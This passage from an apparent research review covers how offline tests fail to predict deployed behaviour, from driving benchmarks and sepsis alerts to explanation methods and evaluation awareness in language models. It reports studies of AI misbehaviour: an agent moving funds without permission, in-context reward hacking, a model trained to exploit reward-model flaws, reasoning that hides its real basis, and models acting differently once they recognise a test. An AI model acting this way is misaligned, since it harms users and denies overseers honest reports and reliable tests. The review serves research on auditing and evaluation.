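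*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer relation. The paper compares published results for eight driving systems with scores on both NAVSIM, a test built from real recordings, and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90.

NAVSIM differs from older tests on recordings because it doesn't measure how far the planned path is from the human's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, explain that it moves a simulated car along the plan for four seconds, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

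NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

where NC is for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress along the route, TTC for keeping a safe time margin before a possible collision, and C for comfort. The test is still mostly open-loop, because the model plans only once and nobody reacts to it.

| Study | Systems compared | Score on recordings | Correlation with driving score |
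|---|---|---|---|
| Aich and colleagues | 82 variants of one design | Steering sorted into three classes | 0.22 |
| Aich and colleagues | The same | Steering error relative to the human's angle | 0.56 |
| Aich and colleagues | The same | Error weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 published systems | Distance from the human's path | −0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 published systems | NAVSIM, collisions only | 0.45 |
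| Wang and colleagues | The same | NAVSIM, progress only | 0.83 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | NAVSIM, whole score | 0.90 |

The figures from Wang and colleagues are rank correlations, and the others are ordinary correlations. A negative correlation is expected for distance, since a smaller distance should go with better driving. The standard formula gives −0.14 for the seven pairs of values that Wang and colleagues list, which differs from the figure they report, but with so few systems neither figure can be distinguished from no relation.

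The correlation of 0.90 is also imprecise because it comes from only eight systems. Its 95% interval runs roughly from 0.5 to 0.98. Of the 28 possible pairs of systems, 25 rank in the same order on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and 3 rank in the opposite order. The driving scores in those three pairs differ by 6 to 9 points, and the same system's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, so chance may account for some of the reversals.

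Two of the three reversals involve SafeDrive, a cautious system that ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulator's penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful, because they also say the scores they compare come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately. They also suggest, more plausibly, that a car that keeps its distance from everyone looks safe in a recording but may never find a gap in traffic that reacts to it.

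These studies disagree partly because of how they score driving. When the score is distance from the human's path, a metre to the left counts the same as a metre to the right, even if one of them leads into another car. Guo and colleagues add that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular collection of recordings, show simple driving straight ahead, so a model that ignores its cameras can do well there. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that distance from a recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving on its own.

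But the score can't be the whole explanation, because when Aich and colleagues tried the NAVSIM score on their own models, it tracked driving less well than their weighted error did. The choice of systems probably matters too. The eight published systems range from 46 to 89 points in driving, and systems that far apart are easier to rank, just as benchmarks rank generations of language models better than models released together. The 82 models were variants of one design, and many differed only in length of training or in how much of the network the researchers had switched off at random.

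The relation can be close among models of similar design, though. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo in which one family of models received more data and computing power, and its failures on simulated roads fell predictably with its error on recordings. The relation did not hold between families, much as models with different pretraining could lie on different lines in the image experiments.

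### Agents that meet their own mistakes

A language model working through a long task reads its own earlier output before each new step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a simple job, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, so that neither missing knowledge nor poor planning could explain a failure. They then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Models made more errors when that record contained more errors. Larger models also showed this effect, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not.

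Feedback can matter even if its effect at each step is small. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, and each error in its history adds 2 percentage points to that rate. Over 100 steps it makes about 3.1 errors on average, compared with 1 if past errors had no effect. A test that always supplies a correct history would measure only the 1% error rate.

A model's mistakes can also persist through their effects on the world outside it. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied models that repeatedly revise their work in response to results. When a model rewrote social-media posts to attract more engagement, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another example, an agent gets an error message because it doesn't have enough money for a payment, so it moves funds from a different account without permission.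 A single-round test would miss both problems, so Pan and colleagues recommend testing over more rounds of feedback.

The largest gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in these studies comes from household robots. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested two earlier systems that learn a person's routine and put objects where that person will want them. The original tests had replayed fixed records of people's days. Patel and Chernova instead let the robots' actions change a simulated home, retrained the systems every five days on what had happened, and compared two kinds of simulated user. One was scripted to keep to the recorded routine as far as possible. The other used a language model to decide whether to accept each of the robot's actions, undo it or move the object somewhere else.

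| System | F1 on fixed records | F1 with scripted user | F1 with responsive user | Net actions saved, responsive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | −159.9% |

STREAK scored slightly higher than SLaTe-PRO on fixed records, but with the responsive user it created about 1.6 extra actions for every action the person would have taken alone. With the scripted user, who didn't respond to the robot's judgement, both systems had already lost more than half their score, which suggests that the altered home was enough to cause errors. Adding the user's reactions made little further difference to SLaTe-PRO but made STREAK much worse.

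As a possible fix, Patel and Chernova retrained their system only on actions the user had accepted, but it then saved fewer actions, by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user. They suggest that leaving out the robot's mistakes made the training data less like the homes the robot would face.

They also had a language model choose the robot's actions directly, from up to 14 days of records. It saved 19.5% of actions with the scripted user but created 174.5% more with the responsive one. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would perform. Their own system saved 17.7% with the responsive user, so the task was still possible with feedback. No real people took part, and the size of the drop depends on how closely the language model simulating the user imitates an annoyed person.

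### Predictions that guide treatment

Hospitals use Epic's sepsis model to warn staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, compared with the developer's 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the difference comes from the stricter definition of sepsis that Lasko and colleagues pointed out.

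Doctors often suspect sepsis, order tests and start antibiotics before a patient meets the formal definition, and these steps appear in the records. In a later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before the patient met the definition. When they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

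Much of the model's apparent skill therefore seems to have come from the decisions it was supposed to prompt. This indicates what feedback could do, though it isn't itself feedback from the model's outputs. If doctors came to rely on the alert and waited for it before ordering tests, the traces that triggered it would disappear. The researchers found the model's dependence on these decisions using only stored records, cutting each one off at the first sign of treatment. An open-loop test can therefore expose some problems of this kind if the tester knows where to cut the records.

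Accuracy after release can also be misleading, because a model can harm patients and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

In an invented example, 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones all receive radiotherapy. After a year, 80 of the first group and 50 of the second are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 80% and 50%. The hospital then spares patients radiotherapy if their predicted chance of survival is below 60%. But radiotherapy works well on fast-growing tumours, and without it only 20 in 100 of these patients survive the year.

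| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after a year, slow-growing | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Alive after a year, fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Thirty more people die, and the AUC goes up because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected. The predicted survival rate of 50% would be visibly wrong, but retraining would change it to 20% and make the decision to withhold treatment look right.

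Monitoring whether predicted risks match actual rates isn't a sufficient safeguard either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions match the rates both before and after release can't have been useful for the decision. If a prediction of 50% was right for a group before release and is still right afterwards, using the model hasn't changed that group's survival. To learn whether the model helps, the hospital has to compare deaths with and without it.

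### An urn model of police patrols

Predictions change what happens to people in both prognosis and policing, but in policing they can also change what gets recorded. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) use a mathematical model to study this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, so their results are not findings about any actual police force.

In a simple model of this feedback, an urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each of two districts. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, returns it and sends a patrol to the matching district. If the patrol discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other district that day go unrecorded.

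Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 12% of visits to district A and 10% of visits to district B, and the urn starts with 10 balls for each. A fair division would send about 55% of patrols to A, since 12/(12 + 10) = 0.545. If we ignore chance, A's share of the balls instead reaches 61% when B has 100 balls, 72% when B has 1,000 and 80% when B has 10,000. It keeps rising towards 100% because A has a higher discovery rate and also receives a growing share of the visits. If the two rates are equal, the share settles at a level that depends on chance in the early draws.

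The model would look accurate throughout, because most recorded crime would be in A, as it predicted. Crimes reported by residents reduce the effect, since they enter the record regardless of where the patrols go, but Ensign and colleagues show that these reports don't eliminate it.

The remedy resembles the weighting used for logged decisions. When a patrol discovers a crime, the force adds the ball only with a probability equal to the other district's current share of the urn. If A receives 80% of patrols, only 20% of the crimes discovered there add a ball, compared with 80% of those discovered in B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and the urn approaches the fair 55%. It works because the force knows how likely it was to send each patrol. The remedy would not correct for patrols that search harder for crime in one district than in the other.

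### When feedback is small enough to ignore

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, gives a condition under which a developer can rely on past data despite feedback. His main example is finance, where traders act on a forecast and their orders move the price. He first shows how feedback can reverse the ranking of two models that use the same signal to forecast price changes. The bold model forecasts the full change the signal predicts, and the cautious one forecasts a quarter of it. Trading on a forecast pushes the price in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on how much money is traded on it.

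| Strength of the push | Squared error, bold model | Squared error, cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

These errors leave out random noise, which adds the same amount to each. On past data, where the push is 0, the bold model is clearly better. It remains better while few traders use it, but becomes worse once the push exceeds 0.6. If nobody was acting on such forecasts when the past data was collected, that data can't show how large the push will be after release.

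The condition limits the difference between a model's average loss when people act on it and when they don't:

|gap| ≤ L × average of (κ × size of action)

L is the most that the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit. The size of the action measures how strongly people act on the forecast, and κ measures how far each unit of action can move the distribution of outcomes, using the earth mover's distance, as Perdomo and colleagues do. The developer can ignore feedback if the right-hand side is small compared with the differences that matter to them.

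In the earlier loan example, each point of forecast raised the default rate by half a point, so κ is 0.5. If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the group's default rate, L is 1. The first forecast was 10, which gives a limit of 1 × 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, and the forecast was in fact 5 points too low. If the bank had used forecasts for only one loan in fifty, the average action would have been 0.2 and the limit 0.1 points. A simple model can therefore have more feedback than a complicated one if more decisions depend on it.

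The bound covers only one step. It assumes that the model encounters the same situations as before and that its action changes only the next outcome. These assumptions fit a single lending decision, but not a car or a household robot, whose early actions change the situations it encounters later.

A developer also needs a value for κ. For some uses, common sense is enough, since a label on an old satellite picture can't alter the land. Otherwise the developer needs data in which the actions varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as in a randomised trial. Schmitt shows that when the effect of an action is linear, the error in estimating it shrinks with the square root of the number of such cases.

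Because the bound is an average, a small value doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 pneumonia patients and, because of a model's predictions, sends home 100 whom it would otherwise have admitted. If each of those 100 becomes 20 percentage points more likely to die, there would be 20 more deaths. The bound would still allow the model's error rate to change by at most 0.2 percentage points, which a developer might well ignore.

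## Do explanations reveal failures that tests miss?

In the pneumonia project, the warning came from a one-line rule that specialists could read. Researchers have since tested whether explanations of opaque models can give similar warnings, including to people who don't know what to look for.

### Showing explanations to people

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

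The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw which parts of each photograph had most influenced the prediction, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

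No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. The two mistakes were also evidence that the classifier relied on snow, and 17 students distrusted it before they saw any explanations. The explanations mainly helped students choose between suspicions they could already have formed from the mistakes.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is closer to the question, because the wrong model scored higher on the ordinary test. Two classifiers sorted posts from online discussion groups about atheism and Christianity. The posts contained headers and writers' names that gave away the group, and the researchers removed many of these clues before training the second classifier. They then tested both classifiers on websites about the two subjects.

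| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained with many of the clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, saw explanations of each classifier's predictions on up to six posts, with up to six influential words per post. With all four explanation methods, they were good at picking the classifier that did better on the websites.

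In a follow-up, similar participants marked words that they thought the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took each chain of participants about 11 minutes and improved accuracy on the websites, which the participants had never seen. The participants could improve the classifier because they knew that an author's name is not an argument for or against religion, which the training data didn't show.

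### A shortcut in a public benchmark

The wolf classifier's shortcut was deliberate, but explanations have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planned. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used an older method, Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above the rest, was 81.60% for the neural network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier, and the difference was not statistically significant.

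The researchers made *heatmaps* by dividing each classifier's output among the image's pixels. The neural network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's centred on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. The older classifier stopped classifying a horse photograph as "horse" when they removed the tag, and classified a picture of a sports car as "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output. The test photographs also contained the tags, and the people who assembled the benchmark had not noticed them.

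A person can spot such a shortcut only if they look at the right heatmaps, so the researchers wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps, letting a person check a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For the older classifier's horse photographs, the program found one group in which the classifier relied on the horse and rider, two in which it relied on the tag, and one in which it relied on hurdles and other riding scenery.

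The program also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. Photographs had to be square, so the researchers had filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used to recognise them. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's answers.

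Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the older classifier to miss horses in real use. They confirmed by editing pictures that it relied on the tag, but didn't measure how much accuracy it would lose on a new collection of photographs.

### Planted shortcuts

If a developer doesn't know a shortcut exists, the available pictures may not contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the added feature if putting it in images from other classes changed the prediction to the class that had it in training more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, the prediction changed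 this way less than 10% of the time.

If a network relied on the tag or the stripes, its heatmaps usually highlighted that mark in images that contained it. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blur. Heatmaps also often highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no useful warning when images lack the tag, but their figures are less clear. With three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between heatmaps from normal networks and from networks that relied on the tag was only 0.32 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. By their own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity. The heatmaps therefore did differ, but a reader couldn't tell from this alone what was wrong, and heatmaps from two normal networks might differ as much.

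They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were told that the model might rely on a shortcut and others were not. The medians were:

| What participants saw | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, model with shortcut | Warned, normal model | Warned, model with shortcut |
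|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and were shown the importance of named concepts tended to reject the model with the shortcut. Concept importance measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so someone has to suspect the tag before they can test for it.

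The explanations may still have helped a little. Without a warning, participants who saw heatmaps or concepts gave the model with the shortcut a median rating of 3, one point lower than the normal model, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who is unsure about a model might still release it.

The discovery of the horse tag shows that experts can sometimes use heatmaps to find a shortcut they did not suspect. A fifth of their horse photographs contained the tag, which gave them an advantage over a developer whose pictures lack the shortcut.

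### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each of three planted marks, they trained 100 networks that relied on the mark and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

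With heatmaps, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one collection of shapes and 99% to 100% accurate on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second collection, it was at least 98% accurate even for pictures that lacked the mark and belonged to classes unconnected with it. The researchers could see nothing in these heatmaps that would help a person.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity measures in the earlier study. In a test with invented explanations, the measure for pictures without the mark gave almost the same score to heatmaps of pure noise (0.996) as to ideal heatmaps (0.991).

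Their reply shows that the information can be there, but not that a developer could use it to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they used the mark. A developer who could build such a training set would already know about the mark, and could simply add it to some pictures and see whether the predictions changed.

Simple changes to the input can uncover shortcuts without any explanation of the model. Lee and colleagues describe a task in which models must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers found that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one sentence, which meant that the datasets contained clues unrelated to the reasoning they were supposed to test. Lee and colleagues note that people often discover such problems by chance or intuition, and hope that better explanations will make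 the search more systematic.

### Two rules for bracket strings

The experiments so far mostly looked for a particular shortcut. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a model's internals on familiar data could show which of two rules it would follow on new data. They trained 270 small *transformers*, the type of network used in most language models, to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted the training data:

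- The *equal-count rule* accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- The *nesting rule* also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Training and matched test |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Training and matched test |
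|)( | Accept | Reject | New strings only |

The first three brackets of the last string are two closing brackets and one opening bracket, which breaks the nesting rule. The fourth bracket makes the totals equal again.

All the models scored at least 99% on matched data. On 1,000 new strings that satisfy the equal-count rule, 66 models accepted every string, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Changing only the random seed sometimes changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. This is an example of underspecification in which the researchers knew exactly what the competing rules were.

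The internal evidence came from *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each earlier position gets. Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. Some heads distinguished positions by whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. On "())(", for example, such a head would give the third bracket more or less weight than the rest. The equal-count rule needs only the totals, so a model that tracks these positions has probably learned something about nesting.

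Li and colleagues looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head, so checking for one would miss the rest.

A developer could also guess the rule from how a model was trained. In tests on 120 held-out models, predictions based on the attention heads had an AUC of 0.85, while predictions based on three training settings, including the number of layers, had an AUC of 0.95. The heads were the better predictor for models trained with a combination of settings absent from the predictor's training data, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the settings. Inspecting the attention heads was therefore most useful when no similar models had been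 studied before.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A head that tracks nesting need not help the model apply the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making all the heads in a model give equal weight to every earlier position, and found that the effect depended on which kind of head the model had:

- *Violation-detecting heads* give more weight to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Models with these heads rejected fewer of the new strings after the change, so the heads had apparently been helping.
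- *Sign-matching heads* do the same if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, but otherwise favour the positions where nothing is wrong. Models with these heads rejected more of the new strings after the change, so the heads had apparently been getting in the way.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests a reason. Every new string ends with equal totals, so the head gives most weight to the positions where nothing is wrong and least to those that show the string is badly nested. On familiar strings that break the nesting rule, the totals always differ, and the head often points to the violation. Li and colleagues do not settle the cause, but they suggest that such heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on new data.

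This reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones.

Changing the heads reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who experimented only on familiar strings could therefore have concluded that a head was unimportant when it mattered a great deal on new ones. The attention patterns met the predictive standard, one of three that Lee and colleagues set for explanations, even where the obvious causal claim, that the head carries out the nesting rule, was false.

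Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main clause's auxiliary, so a model could learn to move either "the first auxiliary" or "the main auxiliary" to the front. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The correct question begins with "Does", but the simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, produces one that begins with "Doesn't".

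Here, 76% of the models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary used the correct rule on new sentences. Based on the published figures, about 67% of all 79 models did so, so having such a head is a fairly weak sign that a model will use the correct rule. Removing these heads hardly changed the models' behaviour.

### Predicting wrong answers from causal features

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They wanted to predict whether its answer to a given prompt would be right after the prompts had changed. In one task, the model says whether a price lies between two amounts, which requires comparing the price with each of them. Their most successful method works as follows:

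1. Start with an account of the intermediate results that the model uses to answer familiar prompts correctly.
2. Find the part of its internal activity that carries one of these results, by copying that part from one prompt to another and checking that the answer changes as it should.
3. Run the model on a new prompt, and copy the same part into several familiar prompts that it answers correctly.
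4. Check whether the answers to the familiar prompts change as the copied result implies. If they do, the model is probably using its usual method on the new prompt, and its answer is probably right.

The obvious alternative is to use the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The table compares the best version of each approach by AUC, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones.

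| Task | What changed | Model's accuracy | AUC, answer probability | AUC, copied features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choose the right name to complete a sentence | Language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Follow an instruction | Longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

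Copying features gave the best predictions on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. It worked best when researchers understood the model's method well, as with the names. The gain was small for the exam questions, where they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format.

A probe that reads a model's internals can learn a shortcut of its own if nobody has established what those internals do. One probe, trained on the last word of the price prompts, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.955 on familiar prompts, but its AUC fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed.

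The two studies involved different predictions, though this result seems to conflict with the bracket experiments, in which some heads predicted a rule while working against it. Li and colleagues compared many models and used a head as a sign of what each model had learned. Huang and colleagues studied one model and asked whether its usual method was working on a particular prompt, so it mattered that they had found the features that method actually used.

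Li and colleagues made their predictions from familiar data alone, before the models had seen a new string, whereas Huang and colleagues' method has to run the model on each new prompt. Their method could flag a doubtful answer during use, but a developer could use it before release to find out which changes would cause trouble only if examples of those changes were already available.

### Hidden objectives and written reasoning

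A more open-ended test is to ask people to find a language model's problem without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automatic scoring systems used in training would rate highly, including exploiting their known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective, and three discovered it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts.

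The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it. This suggests that access to more than the model's answers helps. But the successful teams could search the training data as well as study the model's internals, so the comparison doesn't show how much the internals contributed. The teams also knew they were looking for something, like the warned participants in the dog-breed study.

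In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning states the real reasons for its answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark about which answer an expert would choose, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

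Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current models. At rates like these, finding a bad basis for an answer in a model's reasoning is useful evidence, but not finding one is weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of those cases. Among the answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint, about 43% would depend on it (0.375 out of 0.875).

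### What explanations have predicted, and at what size

The clearest forecasts of behaviour on new data, using only familiar data, have been for small models. People who read lists of the words that most influenced two simple text classifiers could tell which would do better on new websites. Attention patterns predicted which rule models trained on bracket sequences would follow, but the largest of these models had about 153,000 parameters. At 19 million parameters, the same approach gave only modestly better predictions than the overall rate.

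In an 8-billion-parameter model, causal features predicted wrong answers well on tasks whose mechanism researchers had already worked out, but the predictions required running the model on the new prompts. Heatmaps have exposed real shortcuts in image classifiers, mostly when the pictures contained the shortcut and someone edited them to confirm it. Explanations are therefore most useful to a developer about to release a large language model as a source of possible failures to test for. An explanation that reveals no problems gives the developer little reason to skip the tests.

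## Do models behave the same when they recognise a test?

Unlike image classifiers, language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and may then behave differently. Recognising a test is called *evaluation awareness*.

Tests often contain signs that they are tests, such as a multiple-choice layout, made-up data or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke bad behaviour. If every test case contains such a sign, a model that never deletes files without permission gets the same score as one that refrains only when it sees the sign. The second model could still delete files without permission in deployment, even if the requests there covered the same subjects. This is another case of underspecification, with the signs of a test in place of the metal marker on the X-rays. It is harder to fix, because a tester who writes new cases may put the signs into those too.

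The size of the problem depends on how much more often the model takes test cases for tests than real ones, and on how much this changes its behaviour. If nothing else differs, then

bad behaviour in tests − bad behaviour in use = (t − u) × (a − b)

Suppose a model classifies 90% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests. It behaves badly in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 5% of the others. It then behaves badly in 1.4% of test cases and 4.6% of real ones. If it behaved badly at the same rate whether or not it classified a case as a test, the test and real rates would match however well it recognised tests.

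Discussions of evaluation awareness often run together four claims that need different evidence:

1. A model can tell tests from real use when someone asks it to.
2. Its internal activity differs between tests and real use.
3. It mentions that it is in a test without anyone asking.
4. It behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

Evidence for the first three says something about t and u, but only the fourth claim concerns the difference between a and b.

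### Telling tests from use when asked

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. The models' AUC for ranking test transcripts above real ones reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives about 0.92 as the upper limit for people.

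Li and colleagues ran a similar study with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

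These figures depend on the choice of transcripts, and a different mix could change which model seems most aware. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a model that called every chat a test and everything else real would have an AUC of 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the responses in a real transcript. All the models they compared tended to rate Claude's responses as less test-like than those of GPT or Gemini models.

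Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Differences in internal activity

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for differences in how six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters internally process tests and real requests. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues (2025). Each pair set the same task, once as a real user's request and once as an evaluation. They averaged the difference in a network's activity between the two versions to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the resulting activity lay along it. At each model's best layer, this simple probe separated real ChatGPT requests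 from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than guessing.

Devbunova shows how such a probe can mislead. Researchers usually train it on benchmark questions and chatbot requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova trained a probe this way on an 8-billion-parameter model, then rewrote the real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the real requests in academic language, without the exam layout, had almost no effect on the probe's labels.

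A probe that Devbunova trained on tests and real requests in both layouts mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The model's activity may therefore carry information about a prompt's purpose as well as its layout. But Devbunova trained and tested this probe on prompts from the same four collections, so it could also have learned to tell the collections apart.

Heidari and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using pairs in which both versions of a prompt share a style and topic. But they tested the probe on real requests and benchmark questions that were not matched in this way, so the AUC may still partly reflect differences in subject or length.

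### Unprompted remarks about testing

Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) reports how this rate changed during one stage of training for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The stage rewarded success at tasks and came before any safety training. In tests that OpenAI had run with the research organisation Apollo Research, the model had chances to deceive or break rules. The share of these runs that mentioned an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%. On hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero.

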